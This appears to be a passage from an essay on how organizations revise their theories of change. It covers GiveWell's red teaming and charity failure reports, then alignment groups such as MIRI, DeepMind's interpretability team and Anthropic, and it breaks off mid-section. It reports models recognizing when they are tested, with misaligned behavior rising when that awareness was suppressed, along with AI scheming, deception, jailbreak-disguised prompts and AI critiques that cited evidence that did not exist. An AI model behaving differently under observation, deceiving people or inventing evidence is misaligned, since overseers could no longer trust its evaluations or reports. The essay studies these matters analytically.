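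At least one suspected overestimate turned out to be an underestimate. The red team thought vaccination in parts of Nigeria might have been rising faster without New Incentives than GiveWell had assumed, which would have meant that GiveWell had overestimated the program's cost-effectiveness by about 10%. After checking newer surveys, GiveWell concluded that vaccination had been rising more slowly than it had assumed, and raised its cost-effectiveness estimate by 8–20%. On its mistakes page, GiveWell says only that it revised its figures to account for the rise in vaccination, so a reader would probably assume that the estimate fell.

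GiveWell rated its progress on all 14 issues from 0 to 10. These four had the lowest scores:

| Issue | Score | Progress by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effects the models may miss, such as vaccines slowing the spread of a disease | 4 | GiveWell had consulted modelers about vaccines but hadn't looked at other programs systematically |
| Other ways to reach people, such as adding vitamin A to food | 5 | It had done little work on alternatives to its top charities' methods |
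| Whether its grants lead other funders to give more or less | 5 | It had commissioned an outside review but postponed most other work after the American aid cuts |
| Models that are too complicated | 5 | It had added short versions but hardly simplified the full ones |

Checking data, consulting experts and making estimates consistent each scored 8, the highest score. These improve GiveWell's estimates for programs it already funds. Two of the low scores concern bigger questions, whether GiveWell should fund other ways to deliver vitamin A and nets, and whether its money partly replaces someone else's. Bad answers to these would threaten more of its theory of change, so single-loop learning seems to be going faster than double-loop learning. But the bigger questions are harder to answer, and the aid cuts made other funders' behavior less predictable.

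### Does publishing failures help?

Publishing failures is supposed to inform others, commit the organization to a fix and let outsiders check its work.

The evidence that public failure reports inform others is weak. Engineers Without Borders Canada's *2012 EWB Failure Report* included a story called "Failure to Learn from the Failure Report". Five years later, students in the Sherbrooke University chapter admitted that they had ignored past lessons about organizing their annual event, even though a failure report existed. If a chapter doesn't use its own organization's report, outsiders are even less likely to find and act on it.

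Publishing its planned fixes has held GiveWell to some of them more firmly than others. It let its 2020 plan for publishing research slip for years. After the red teaming, it also planned to explain publicly why it usually funds single health programs instead of whole health systems, but it hadn't done so by December 2025. It did report back on the red teaming in 2025, as promised. Because it had committed to a list of issues and a forecast in dollars, not reporting back would have been more noticeable.

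There is better evidence that outsiders find errors. In 2018 GiveWell counted one funding gap twice and recommended $100,000 too much for Deworm the World, a program run by Evidence Action. GiveWell learned of the error from Deworm the World. After the red teaming, a critic argued that the red team had missed publication bias (studies with good results are more likely to get published) in the main review of vitamin A trials. But Deworm the World and the critic were checking GiveWell's research and decisions rather than its list of mistakes, which is more useful for checking whether GiveWell later did what it said it would.

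### How donors react

Good wrote that EWB had not lost any donors because of its failure reports. That is encouraging, but donors who leave don't always explain why, and EWB can't count the people who read a report and decided not to give. Boss reports in *Thriving on Failure* that after Scott Gilmore, a founder of Admitting Failure, posted a critique of his own management decisions, two donors told him they approved. When No Lean Season stopped raising money, a GiveWell employee told NPR, "It makes us trust them more." GiveWell evidently meant this, since it went on to fund other work by Evidence Action, but few donors study charities as closely.

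Washington State University's *You did what with my donation?* (2019) describes experiments on a slightly different situation. Participants gave $1 to a charitable project, and some later learned that the charity had spent their money on another worthwhile project. According to Inside Philanthropy's *What Happens When Nonprofits Don’t Keep Their Promises to Donors?*, these participants felt betrayed and said they would give and volunteer less. The sense of betrayal was stronger among those who had chosen the project themselves.

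This is a problem for adaptive programs. If the tutoring charity raises money for tutoring and spends it on glasses, its donors may feel cheated even if the pupils read better. The charity could instead ask for money to help children read, and explain from the start that its methods may change.

The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Transparency Boosts Donations, Even for Struggling Charities, Study Finds* (2019) covers a study of more than 14,000 non-profit profiles on GuideStar, which rates charities by how much information they provide. But that information was about things like fundraising expenses and governance, and charities that fill in detailed profiles may also be better at raising money. *Call Me Maybe?* (2026) reports an experiment on how donors react when charities voluntarily disclose fraud, which donors may find harder to forgive than a program that didn't work.

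GiveWell has found that openness can hurt fundraising, though its example involves a bad forecast rather than an admission of failure. In November 2021, it announced that it expected to carry over about $110 million because it was raising money faster than it could find good uses for it. It carried over far less. GiveWell thinks the announcement reduced donations, and that many people came to believe it had more money than it could spend.

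None of this shows whether donors give less after a charity admits that a program didn't work. A charity could test this by telling a randomly chosen half of its donors about the failure in its spring letter and the other half in its summer letter, then comparing what the two groups give between the two letters.

### Safe confessions

One complaint about failure reports is that people admit only safe errors. EWB's tenth report supports this complaint, as we would expect from Argyris's work on defensive routines. Admitting that a chess tournament was badly advertised, for example, doesn't threaten anyone senior. One student leader blamed a setback on her "relentless optimism, something I pride myself on", which presents the fault as a virtue. Donors learn little from stories like these, because a charity could publish them whether or not its main programs worked.

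GiveWell has also admitted to more serious misconduct. In 2007, two of its staff promoted it in blog comments and emails, in some cases deliberately hiding who they were. GiveWell published an apology, the penalties and a recording of the board meeting. Old errors are easier to admit, so the 2024 entries, which concern programs GiveWell was still raising money for, are better evidence of candor.

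Candor can also become marketing. Good lists attracting new staff as one benefit of EWB's reports, and she built a business on the idea. GiveWell (2010) commended EWB for disclosing its failures but noted that it had not reviewed EWB's work in depth. EWB deserved the praise, but a hurried donor could mistake that praise for a recommendation.

Self-criticism is a greater burden for small organizations. GiveWell's red team used about 40 weeks of staff time (five people for two weeks on each of four charities), not counting their helpers. At a charity with four employees, that much work would take everyone ten weeks. A small charity may also depend on one or two funders, so a bad reaction from one of them could close it. Candid's *Is it Safe to Fail…?* suggests an anonymous digest of mistakes when full openness isn't possible. Anonymity protects the charity, but it also prevents outsiders from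 checking whether the charity fixed anything.

AI may reduce the staff time needed for red teaming. In 2025 GiveWell asked AI models to criticize its research on six kinds of program, which took about 75 minutes of staff time for each. *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) reports that only about 15% of the critiques were useful, though by December GiveWell's informal impression was closer to 30%. With 15 critiques per report, those rates would give between two and five useful ones. Some critiques cited evidence that didn't exist, such as focus groups in Kenya and Malawi. A small charity could use this method if someone there knows the program well enough to throw out the useless critiques.

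### Slips and wrong theories

Many published mistakes are slips, in which an organization fails to do something it already knows how to do, as when GiveWell counted a funding gap twice. A wrong theory, by contrast, is a false belief about how the world works. Based on trials run mostly in the 1980s and 1990s, GiveWell had assumed that only 5–10% of people would have bed nets without a campaign. It now estimates that 23–29% of young children in four African countries would sleep under one anyway, which makes the campaigns 20–25% less cost-effective.

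The tutoring charity might publish one entry of each kind:

| | Slip | Wrong theory |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | We reported 4,400 hours of tutoring, but the true figure was 4,000 | We said better reading would raise exam results, and it didn't |
| Why | A spreadsheet counted March twice | We relied on studies of much younger children |
| What we changed | We corrected the figure and added a check | We stopped promising exam results and asked our funder whether better reading is worth the cost by itself |
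| Who needs to know | Anyone who used the figure | Anyone planning or funding similar tutoring |

An organization can log slips for years without questioning its theory, and donors may take a long log as a sign that it is questioning it. When a log mixes slips with errors in the theory, readers can also miss the entries that matter most. GiveWell, for example, lists its entry on nets alongside one about poor-quality phone calls.

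Organizations would do better to keep a separate record for the theory of change. For each assumption, it would list the organization's original confidence, the evidence since then, and the programs or grants that depend on it. Assumptions that held up should stay in the record too, so readers can see how often the organization was right. Birckmayer and Weiss found that none of the six theories they reviewed was completely right, so a charity whose record shows no wrong assumptions after ten years probably hasn't been testing them.

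## Alignment research groups that changed course

Alignment researchers try to make advanced AI systems do what people intend, even if the systems become more capable than people. A theory of change in this field is an account of what result the research will produce, who will use it (usually the companies building AI) and how that would lower the risk.

Researchers can already test the early steps of a theory of change for alignment research, but the final outcome depends on AI systems that nobody has built yet. Two groups have nevertheless explained publicly why they gave up on their main approach: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, and a Google DeepMind team that studies what happens inside AI models.

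### MIRI's research push of 2017

According to a strategy update by MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, its founders started MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to the alignment problem. This was double-loop learning, because MIRI dropped the assumption that had been the reason for the project.

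From 2013, MIRI focused on "agent foundations", the theory of how an intelligent agent reasons and makes decisions. In 2017 it shifted its main effort to new projects that involved much more programming, and kept most of that work private.

AI companies train their models by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers little by little until its answers improve. Nobody designs the finished network piece by piece, so nobody fully understands it. MIRI wanted to find a different basis for building AI, one that people could understand and align. Its statements imply roughly four assumptions:

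1. A more transparent way to build AI exists.
2. MIRI's researchers can find it.
3. They can find it before someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.
4. Whoever builds AGI will use it.

### "Largely failed"

At the end of 2019, MIRI reported steady progress on its main research project but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He didn't know whether the cause was MIRI's implementation, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory.

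That is a candid answer to Suchman's question about theory failure and implementation failure, and few organizations would publish it. But it leaves other researchers unsure which of the four assumptions to doubt. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) says there was less concrete progress than expected, but not how much MIRI had expected. Neither document cites a result that MIRI had named beforehand as a reason to stop. The work was also private, so outsiders couldn't judge the progress.

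Soares's second reason was that he thought the field was working to a deadline, so a project that moved too slowly was worth abandoning even if its theory was true and it might eventually succeed.

Losing confidence in a theory and expecting AGI sooner can have the same effect on a research plan. Suppose a group gives its theory a 20% chance of being right, needs ten more years to finish, and thinks there is a 60% chance that AGI is at least ten years away. The chance that the work succeeds in time is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%. If an impressive new AI model leads the group to lower its 60% estimate to 20%, that chance falls to 4%, though the theory is as likely to be right as before. A failed experiment that lowered confidence in the theory from 20% to 7% would also reduce it to about 4%. The group might reasonably stop in either case. But the failed experiment should discourage others from trying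 the idea, while the new model shouldn't discourage anyone who can work much faster.

Lack of money didn't force the change. MIRI (2020) called its funding good, and it ran no fundraiser that winter. Some staff left, but MIRI said this was because the organization was moving away from the work they were suited to. The pandemic may have contributed. Many researchers had moved into shared houses in the countryside, and MIRI credited the new arrangement with shorter feedback cycles and more changes of direction, including this one, the biggest. If the move helped prompt the decision, a scheduled review might have prompted it sooner.

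In the comments on MIRI's fundraiser five years later (MIRI, 2025), an employee described a research push that had been "absolutely the right bet" but had produced essentially nothing. The employee dated it to 2020 and 2021, but probably meant the same program. Both claims may be true, since a good bet can still fail. The employee also thought MIRI's internal estimates of a project's chances were fairly well calibrated. Publishing a few dozen of those estimates with their outcomes would let donors check this, as GiveWell's lookback did for its forecasts.

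### From research to policy

After the 2020 statement, MIRI spent two years looking for a better plan. It had listed three possibilities, all of them research plans: housing a variety of research approaches, committing to an entirely new one, or carrying some of the old ideas forward. In 2023, MIRI instead made policy and communication its top priorities.

Stewart (2024) writes in *April 2024 Newsletter* that MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time.

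The first belief changed partly because of how fast AI was advancing. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, were more impressive than some at MIRI had expected. In a poll that fall, its researchers' median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. Bourgon also cited the lack of progress in alignment research, including MIRI's own. This is evidence about the research itself, but he didn't point to a new experiment or a failed prediction.

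The second belief changed because people listened. An article by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide moratorium was the most visited page on *Time* magazine's website for a week. Leading AI scientists and the heads of three AI companies signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When Bourgon attended a forum at the US Senate, the majority leader opened it by asking everyone for their probability of doom.

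MIRI hadn't named any of this in advance as a reason to change its strategy, and Bourgon wrote that MIRI would not have predicted such interest at the start of the year. The evidence could easily have been different, since the public might have ignored the article and the senators might have laughed. It shows that people were willing to discuss the danger, but not that governments would agree to stop a profitable industry.

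Bourgon thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than anything else. That may be right, but such low odds make the new plan hard to test. If MIRI gives a treaty a 5% chance, it should expect several years to pass without one, and it would learn almost nothing from them about whether it chose well. To test the plan, MIRI would need to name earlier signs of success or failure, such as how many governments should have endorsed a halt by a given year.

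The closest thing to such a forecast is in a footnote, where MIRI published an objection to the choice from Lisa Thiergart, who managed its research. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength over the medium to long term. She also expected more from persuading decision-makers at AI companies and building agreement among scientists than from hoping for substantial regulatory success within one to three years.

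Nearly three years later, some evidence supports each side. MIRI noted on its website in fall 2026 that AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees had called for a potential slowdown. Concern grew, as Bourgon had hoped, but these calls came from inside the companies, which Thiergart had wanted to target. They also fall well short of the international halt that MIRI wants. In the same passage, MIRI mentions a series of rogue AI incidents, which might have prompted the calls without any help from MIRI.

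### What MIRI kept

Yudkowsky and Soares published a book in 2025 arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Clara Collier complained in her *Asterisk Magazine* review that the two men were unable to update their beliefs. Yudkowsky had once doubted that neural networks had much potential. Although they now dominate AI, Collier found MIRI's basic story unchanged.

The MIRI employee replied that the argument had never depended on how people built AI. On this view, any system powerful enough to do what people want from it would be very hard to make safe, and networks that nobody designs make the problem worse. This position is consistent, but it means the rise of neural networks can't count as a successful prediction for MIRI either. The employee's better evidence was that current models show some of the deception and hacking MIRI had warned about. We would need MIRI's dated predictions,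 including any that failed, to judge how strong that evidence is.

In 2023 MIRI kept its view of the risk but revised its assumption that technical research was the way to reduce it. Within its strategy, this was double-loop learning. The 2020 decision was closer to single-loop learning, because MIRI dropped one line of research and looked for another.

MIRI still does technical work, but the new work it publicized in 2026 was mostly about governing AI. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) reports that its technical governance team had six papers accepted for a workshop at a leading machine learning conference. Brewer and Barnett's *Announcing* (2025) advertised an eight-week fellowship on the same subject for early 2026. This work follows from the new strategy and doesn't revive the 2017 research.

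Some of MIRI's older research has continued elsewhere. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen introduces a five-person group that includes Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who published agent foundations work with MIRI in 2020. Gillen thinks the research is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and that delaying superintelligence is generally more important. But the group hopes to use AI to work faster, in which case AI progress would speed up the research as well as reduce the time available for it.

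### Explaining a model with a sparse autoencoder

The DeepMind team works on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain an AI model's behavior by studying the computations inside it. A language model turns each word or part of a word in a text into a long list of numbers, called activations. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because the model seems to store concepts as overlapping patterns, so one number may be part of many concepts.

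A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that tries to untangle them. It rewrites the activations as a sum of a few patterns from a very large dictionary:

activations ≈ (strength 1 × pattern 1) + (strength 2 × pattern 2) + …

Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. Some of DeepMind's dictionaries had about 131,000 of them, nearly all with a strength of zero for any given word. To get this result, researchers train the network to minimize:

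reconstruction error + penalty × number of latents in use

Researchers hoped that each latent would stand for a single recognizable concept, such as a question or a threat. They could then look inside a model for signs that it was planning to deceive its users. The developer could use their findings to fix the model or decide not to release it.

Because nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare the latents with, researchers judged SAEs mainly by how accurately they reconstructed the activations with a given number of latents. This risks what Patrizi and colleagues call indicator blindness, because the measure comes from the method's own assumptions. An SAE could keep improving on this measure without helping anyone catch a deceptive model.

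### The test of March 2025

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with something so ambitious, they should already be useful for something. The team chose detecting harmful intent in users' requests to a model.

The researchers trained detectors on 4,046 harmful and harmless prompts to Gemma 2, one of Google's models. They disguised some of the harmful prompts with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training. They also made some harmless prompts look harmful, for example by asking only how many words a harmful-looking text contained. Then they tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that weren't in the training data.

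The baseline was a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the activations. The SAE detectors could use only a few latents. The team predicted that this limit would help on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector restricted to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental features of the training data.

Each score below is the chance that a detector rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

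| Detector | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | Above 0.999 |
| About 20 SAE latents | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | 0.001 lower than on the activations | 0.002 lower | 0.048 lower |

A detector that used a single latent couldn't even fit the training prompts. The last row shows that the SAE lost information needed for the task. A probe using the SAE's reconstruction would misjudge about one in 20 pairs of unfamiliar prompts, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 using the original activations.

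The team first wondered whether its SAEs had done badly because they had never been trained on real chat responses. To test this, the researchers retrained some SAEs on chat data and adjusted others. Both sets did better, but the adjusted ones closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. The lack of chat training therefore explained part of the poor performance, but the prediction still failed.

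SAEs were useful in one way, by helping the team find a flaw in the training data. A latent that responded to question marks revealed that only the harmless training examples contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by looking for question marks. The team cleaned up the data. Smith and colleagues point out that the cleaner data also helped the linear probe, which made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs.

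Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had an advantage in other difficult conditions. SAEs sometimes performed best on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of standard methods didn't consistently improve the results. Simpler methods could also find flaws in data, which had seemed to be a strength of SAEs. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers recall that they had really wanted SAEs to win, but that promising results kept disappearing when they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

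Smith and colleagues decided to put basic research on SAEs aside for the moment. Their own result alone would not have changed their direction, but they also cited other researchers' disappointing results in steering models and making them forget information, and the shortage of convincing successes. They said they might return if they found an important and tractable question, or if someone made significant progress on the method's main problems.

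### The pragmatic turn

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a larger change. The team had given up its aim of completely reverse-engineering neural networks and would instead work directly on problems that might matter for making AGI safe, using whatever method worked.

The team said it changed course partly because SAEs and other ambitious methods had made disappointing progress, which was evidence about its old theory. It also cited the pace of AI. Newer models behaved in ways that earlier ones hadn't, such as detecting when someone was testing them, so researchers could now study these problems directly. The team did not cite funding or departures. It thought the strongest argument was that the new approach seemed to have more impact, which is harder for outsiders to check.

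It also admitted to "significant tactical errors" in its SAE work during 2024. It had spent months improving reconstruction scores without knowing what score would make an SAE useful. Now it wants each project to have a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards a larger goal. It advises researchers who explore without one to set a time limit, ideally two weeks, and extend it at most once.

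The main example comes from another company, Anthropic. When it tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior fell to 0%, but the model had become better at recognizing tests. Jack Lindsey's team found a pattern in the model's activations associated with being tested, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the pattern from one pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better.

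This is good evidence that a partial understanding of a model can be useful, but weaker evidence for DeepMind's procedure, because Lindsey's team began by wondering what would happen if they changed the pattern. Lindsey told DeepMind that he finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful along the way. DeepMind replies that his team has unusually good judgment and early access to new models, which put it in a good position to explore.

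A strict time limit can also lead a team to abandon good ideas. If a good idea has a 30% chance of showing promise in any two-week period, a team that allows one extension will abandon it 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). That may be acceptable if the team has plenty of other ideas to try.

### Did the team give up too early?

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, thought the harmful-intent test provided little evidence about SAEs. In a discussion of the March results, he argued that even a perfect SAE might not beat a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. He thought the team had instead tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. Smith and colleagues had already partly conceded his argument, writing that they were no longer sure an ideal SAE should win.

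How much a loss should lower our confidence in SAEs depends on how often good SAEs would lose. Suppose we begin 50% confident that SAEs capture a model's real concepts, and if they don't, we expect them to lose this contest 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, if good SAEs would lose only 15% of the time, a loss lowers our confidence to about 14%. If they would lose half the time, as Marks's argument might suggest, one loss lowers it only to about 36%, and it would take three independent losses in total to reach about 15%.

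A DeepMind researcher replied that the decision rested on several failed tasks and on flaws in the SAEs themselves. That is a good answer, but the failures weren't entirely independent, because two of Kantamneni's four co-authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on DeepMind's study. Marks accepted that people who had counted on SAEs for a complete and accurate account of a model probably did need to change their minds, though he had never expected that much himself.

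Other researchers defend the goal of a complete account of how a model works. Leo Gao of OpenAI argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that real understanding makes it much easier to find out what is going on in a model. He points to progress in finding circuits (the parts of a network that carry out a particular computation) that are simpler but still describe the model faithfully. DeepMind agrees that there has been some progress with models built to be easier to interpret, but sees no sign that the techniques will become efficient enough for the most advanced models. Supporters of Gao's view could respond by applying the method to larger models and publishing the resources it requires.

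In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh objects to how DeepMind now judges interpretability methods. If every method has to beat simpler tools immediately, researchers will keep whatever wins and may learn little about how models work. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that both camps are right about something important and both miss something.

A broader objection is that basic science shouldn't need a theory of change at all, since Newton could hardly have said beforehand what mechanics would be good for. DeepMind grants that theories of change matter less to someone whose goal is scientific understanding. But people could check the predictions of Newton's theory long before engineers found uses for it. Researchers could test ambitious interpretability in the same way, by using it to predict how a model will behave when they alter part of it.

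Some of DeepMind's proposed tasks are of this kind, so Yogesh's objection doesn't apply to all of them. But DeepMind lets researchers on exploratory projects choose their test after they have found something, which makes it easier to pick one the finding will pass. A second test, chosen before anyone runs it, would guard against that.

### Results since

Because there is no list of true concepts to check against, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses artificial data whose features the researchers already know. Three of the four leading types of SAE found only 7–9% of those features, even though they explained about 71% of the variation in the data.

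This supports DeepMind's admission that it had been measuring the wrong thing. Smith and colleagues couldn't tell whether harmful intent isn't a simple concept inside the model or SAEs are bad at finding concepts. The artificial data gives some support to the second explanation, because the features definitely existed and most SAEs still missed nearly all of them. A real model may store its concepts differently, so the first explanation could also be true.

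None of this rules out a better method. Nanda told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. The evidence against SAEs in their current form is fairly strong, but Nanda's conclusion also covers methods nobody has invented yet, so the "probably" is necessary.

### How the revisions score

| Test | MIRI, 2020 | MIRI, 2023 | DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
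| 1. Dated theory | Partly: MIRI described its aims in 2018 but kept most of the work private | Partly: MIRI had published its views, but not a forecast of how people would react | Partly: the team made its prediction before the result but reported both together |
| 2. Contrary evidence named | Weak: it cites no threshold for stopping | Weak: the decisive events were surprises | Partly: the team predicted which detector would win, but not what result would end the SAE work |
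| 3. Power to change the plan | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 4. Could have come out otherwise | Partly: the researchers judged their own progress | Mostly: the public could have ignored the warnings | Pass: the linear probe could have lost |
| 5. Change recorded | Mostly: it gives reasons, but not the research behind them | Pass: it includes a senior colleague's dissent | Pass: it includes data, rival explanations and past errors |
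| 6. Checkable prediction | Fail: MIRI had no new plan yet | Weak: it gives no dates or intermediate results | Partly: each project should have a test, but the new strategy doesn't |

DeepMind scores best mainly because it had an experiment that could show it was wrong. MIRI's questions were harder to test, but it could still have written down in 2017 what it expected to have by 2020.

DeepMind's March decision was mostly single-loop learning, since the team put one tool aside but kept looking for ways to interpret models. The December change was double-loop learning, because the team also gave up complete understanding as its goal. It kept the assumption that people with its skills can help make AGI safe by studying models closely, and it hasn't said what evidence would count against that assumption.

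The team could also make its conditions for returning to SAEs more specific. It might pick ten practical tasks now, including some that Marks considers fair, and agree to reopen the work if a new kind of SAE beats the best simple method on at least three of them. Someone outside the team should run the comparison, since the team has argued publicly that SAEs will do worse.

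## Whether alignment groups and funders plan for revision

MIRI and DeepMind's interpretability team both explained publicly why they had changed course, but neither had said beforehand what result would lead it to do so. A group that plans for revision writes down its theory of change, names evidence that would count against it, sets a date to review it, and records its revisions and mistakes.

### An audit of six groups

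The Alignment Research Center (ARC) looks for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do, and Timaeus studies how a network's internal structure develops during training. Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden goal while appearing to comply. FAR.AI is a non-profit that researches AI safety. The other two groups are the alignment researchers at Anthropic and the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Anthropic's company-wide safety policy has its own row because it isn't a research agenda.

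In the table, "none found" means a search of the group's list of public posts found nothing. Only the group could confirm that none exists. "Not checked" means the audit did not cover the group's own website, so the cell is not evidence either way. "By outsiders" means Arb Research, a research firm, stated a theory of change for the group's line of work in its 2025 "shallow review" of technical AI safety.

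| Group | Written theory of change | Contrary evidence named in advance | Scheduled review | Record of revisions | Mistake log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | By outsiders | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Timaeus | By outsiders | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Apollo Research | Yes, from 2023 | None found | None found, but it posts occasional updates | Partly: dated posts | None found |
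| FAR.AI | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Anthropic's alignment research | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Anthropic's safety policy | Yes, in a 2026 account of its 2023 thinking | Partly: thresholds for its models, but none found for the policy | Partly: reports on its models' risks every 3–6 months | Yes | Partly: one list of lapses, from 2024 |
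| UK AISI's alignment team | By outsiders | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

Too many cells are unchecked for the table to show how common these practices are. But neither of the two rows with most of the answers includes a result that would make the organization give up its theory, and MIRI and DeepMind have the same gap.

Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) explains how outside audits could make advanced AI safer. In September 2026, Apollo argued that testing a finished model isn't enough, because such tests could not have caught problems like that July's attack on the AI company Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Evaluators would therefore need to work inside AI companies, with the same access as employees. If the 2023 theory assumed that auditors could work from outside, this is an important revision. Apollo could make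 the change easy to see by marking it on the old document, as The Asia Foundation's teams do.

Anthropic keeps the best record of revisions. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its policy and provides marked-up changes for four of them, but not for the largest rewrite. In October 2024 Anthropic also listed four ways it had fallen short of the policy, such as finishing a round of tests three days late. These are slips, in the sense used for mistake logs, and none casts doubt on the theory behind the policy.

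### Does anyone go back and check?

Arb's review covers about 70 research agendas and states a theory of change for most of them. Some of these theories are specific. ARC's agenda, for example, aims to predict a network's outputs at least as accurately as people could estimate them by running the network many times. Anyone could check whether a method does that. The theory for making AI reflect a plurality of human values is vaguer, saying only that democratic principles should be used to guide AI development "somehow".

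The theory of change for the largest agenda, "iterative alignment", is mostly a list of assumptions. The agenda consists of adjusting models until their outputs improve, and Arb estimates that more than 500 people work on it full time. The assumptions include that it will be hard for a model to deceive people on its first attempt, and that training it to do what we want will also stop it from doing what we don't want. Either assumption could prove false, which would be a reason to revise the theory. But Arb's reviewers wrote the list, and they describe the agenda as leaderless, so it is unclear who would make the revision.

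Arb publishes the review every year, tracks work that "didn't pan out" and moves inactive agendas to a section called the Graveyard. These records mainly show whether people are still working on an idea. In the year to November 2025, the review listed 44 outputs on sparse coding, the approach behind sparse autoencoders, more than for any other kind of interpretability. DeepMind's team set aside its basic research on sparse autoencoders that same year. Some of the 44 outputs may even be negative results, so the count is a poor measure of whether the theory survived.

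The reviewers also redraw their categories every year, which makes it harder to follow a theory from one edition to the next. They could choose the ten clearest theories from the previous edition and report what happened to each. At their usual two hours per entry, this would take about 20 hours.

A funder has more power to insist that plans be checked. UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund alignment research with money from governments, companies and charities. According to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions. AISI shortlisted 101 and worked with those applicants to refine their theories of change, plans and budgets. Expert reviewers then assessed the full proposals, and 60 received grants. By then, the program's total funding had reached £27 million.

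Helping applicants with their theories is good practice, particularly since many came from fields such as economics and mathematics. But Valters found that people write more confident theories when money depends on them, and these applicants were refining theirs just before the funding decision. The announcement mentions no plan to revisit the theories later.

Some of the projects would be easy to revisit. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying a way of training AI models that should make them more predictable. They will test whether it works at a meaningful scale, and then whether the predictability helps researchers steer a model towards safer behavior. If it works at scale but doesn't help with steering, AISI will know that the step from predictability to steering failed.

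AISI could do a lookback on all 60 grants after two or three years. It could also include the 41 shortlisted projects it turned down, because some will find money elsewhere and AISI already has their theories of change on file. GiveWell's lookbacks don't include rejected projects. AISI should plan this soon, since some of the alignment team that ran the program have left to start a new organization.

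### A new theory that someone could test

That organization is a non-profit called Resolution, which launched in 2026 as Sequent. Its founders come from AISI's alignment team and Timaeus, so two rows of the audit may soon need rewriting. Before anyone trains a superintelligent AI, Resolution wants stronger grounds for confidence that the AI will behave well in situations its developers can't control. It plans to pursue many lines of theoretical and experimental research at once and to use AI to do much of the work.

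In an unusually frank founding post, the founders call their lines of research bets, "all of which could fail", and doubt that AI will speed up the work in time. If they find only obstacles, they want to be free to warn people loudly, which is one reason they didn't join an AI company.

They don't say how many obstacles, or by when. Their numerical targets are for resources: 40 to 80 staff within two years and an initial $100–150 million. They hope to raise at least ten times as much if they can show that they are exploring many research directions successfully, but don't define success. Each of their main assumptions could have a test. The tests here are suggestions:

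| Assumption | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Theory helps people spot false progress in AI-run research | Results that passed a theoretical check fail replication as often as the rest |
| Research areas help one another when they share an organization | After 18 months, no important result has used ideas from two areas |
| A large organization with good security can get the newest models | AI companies still refuse access after an outside security review |
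| The research will change how companies train advanced AI | By 2029, no company has adopted any of the methods |

The founders' case for a portfolio is that a single success would help. How much protection this gives depends on what the bets have in common. Suppose there are six, each with a 10% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47

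Now suppose that none can succeed unless AI speeds up the research enough, which has a 20% chance of happening, and that each bet would then have a 50% chance. Each still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to about 20%:

0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁶) ≈ 0.20

Resolution should therefore test its assumption about automation early. For example, it could give the same ten research questions to a team that relies heavily on AI and to one that uses it sparingly, and have outsiders judge both sets of results after three months.

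### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set decision points in advance as "if-then" commitments. If a model's abilities passed a threshold, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, the company had to have stricter safeguards in place. If it couldn't meet the requirements in time, it would pause development or delay release. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the pledge to pause.

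In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) described the policy's original theory of change and assessed each part:

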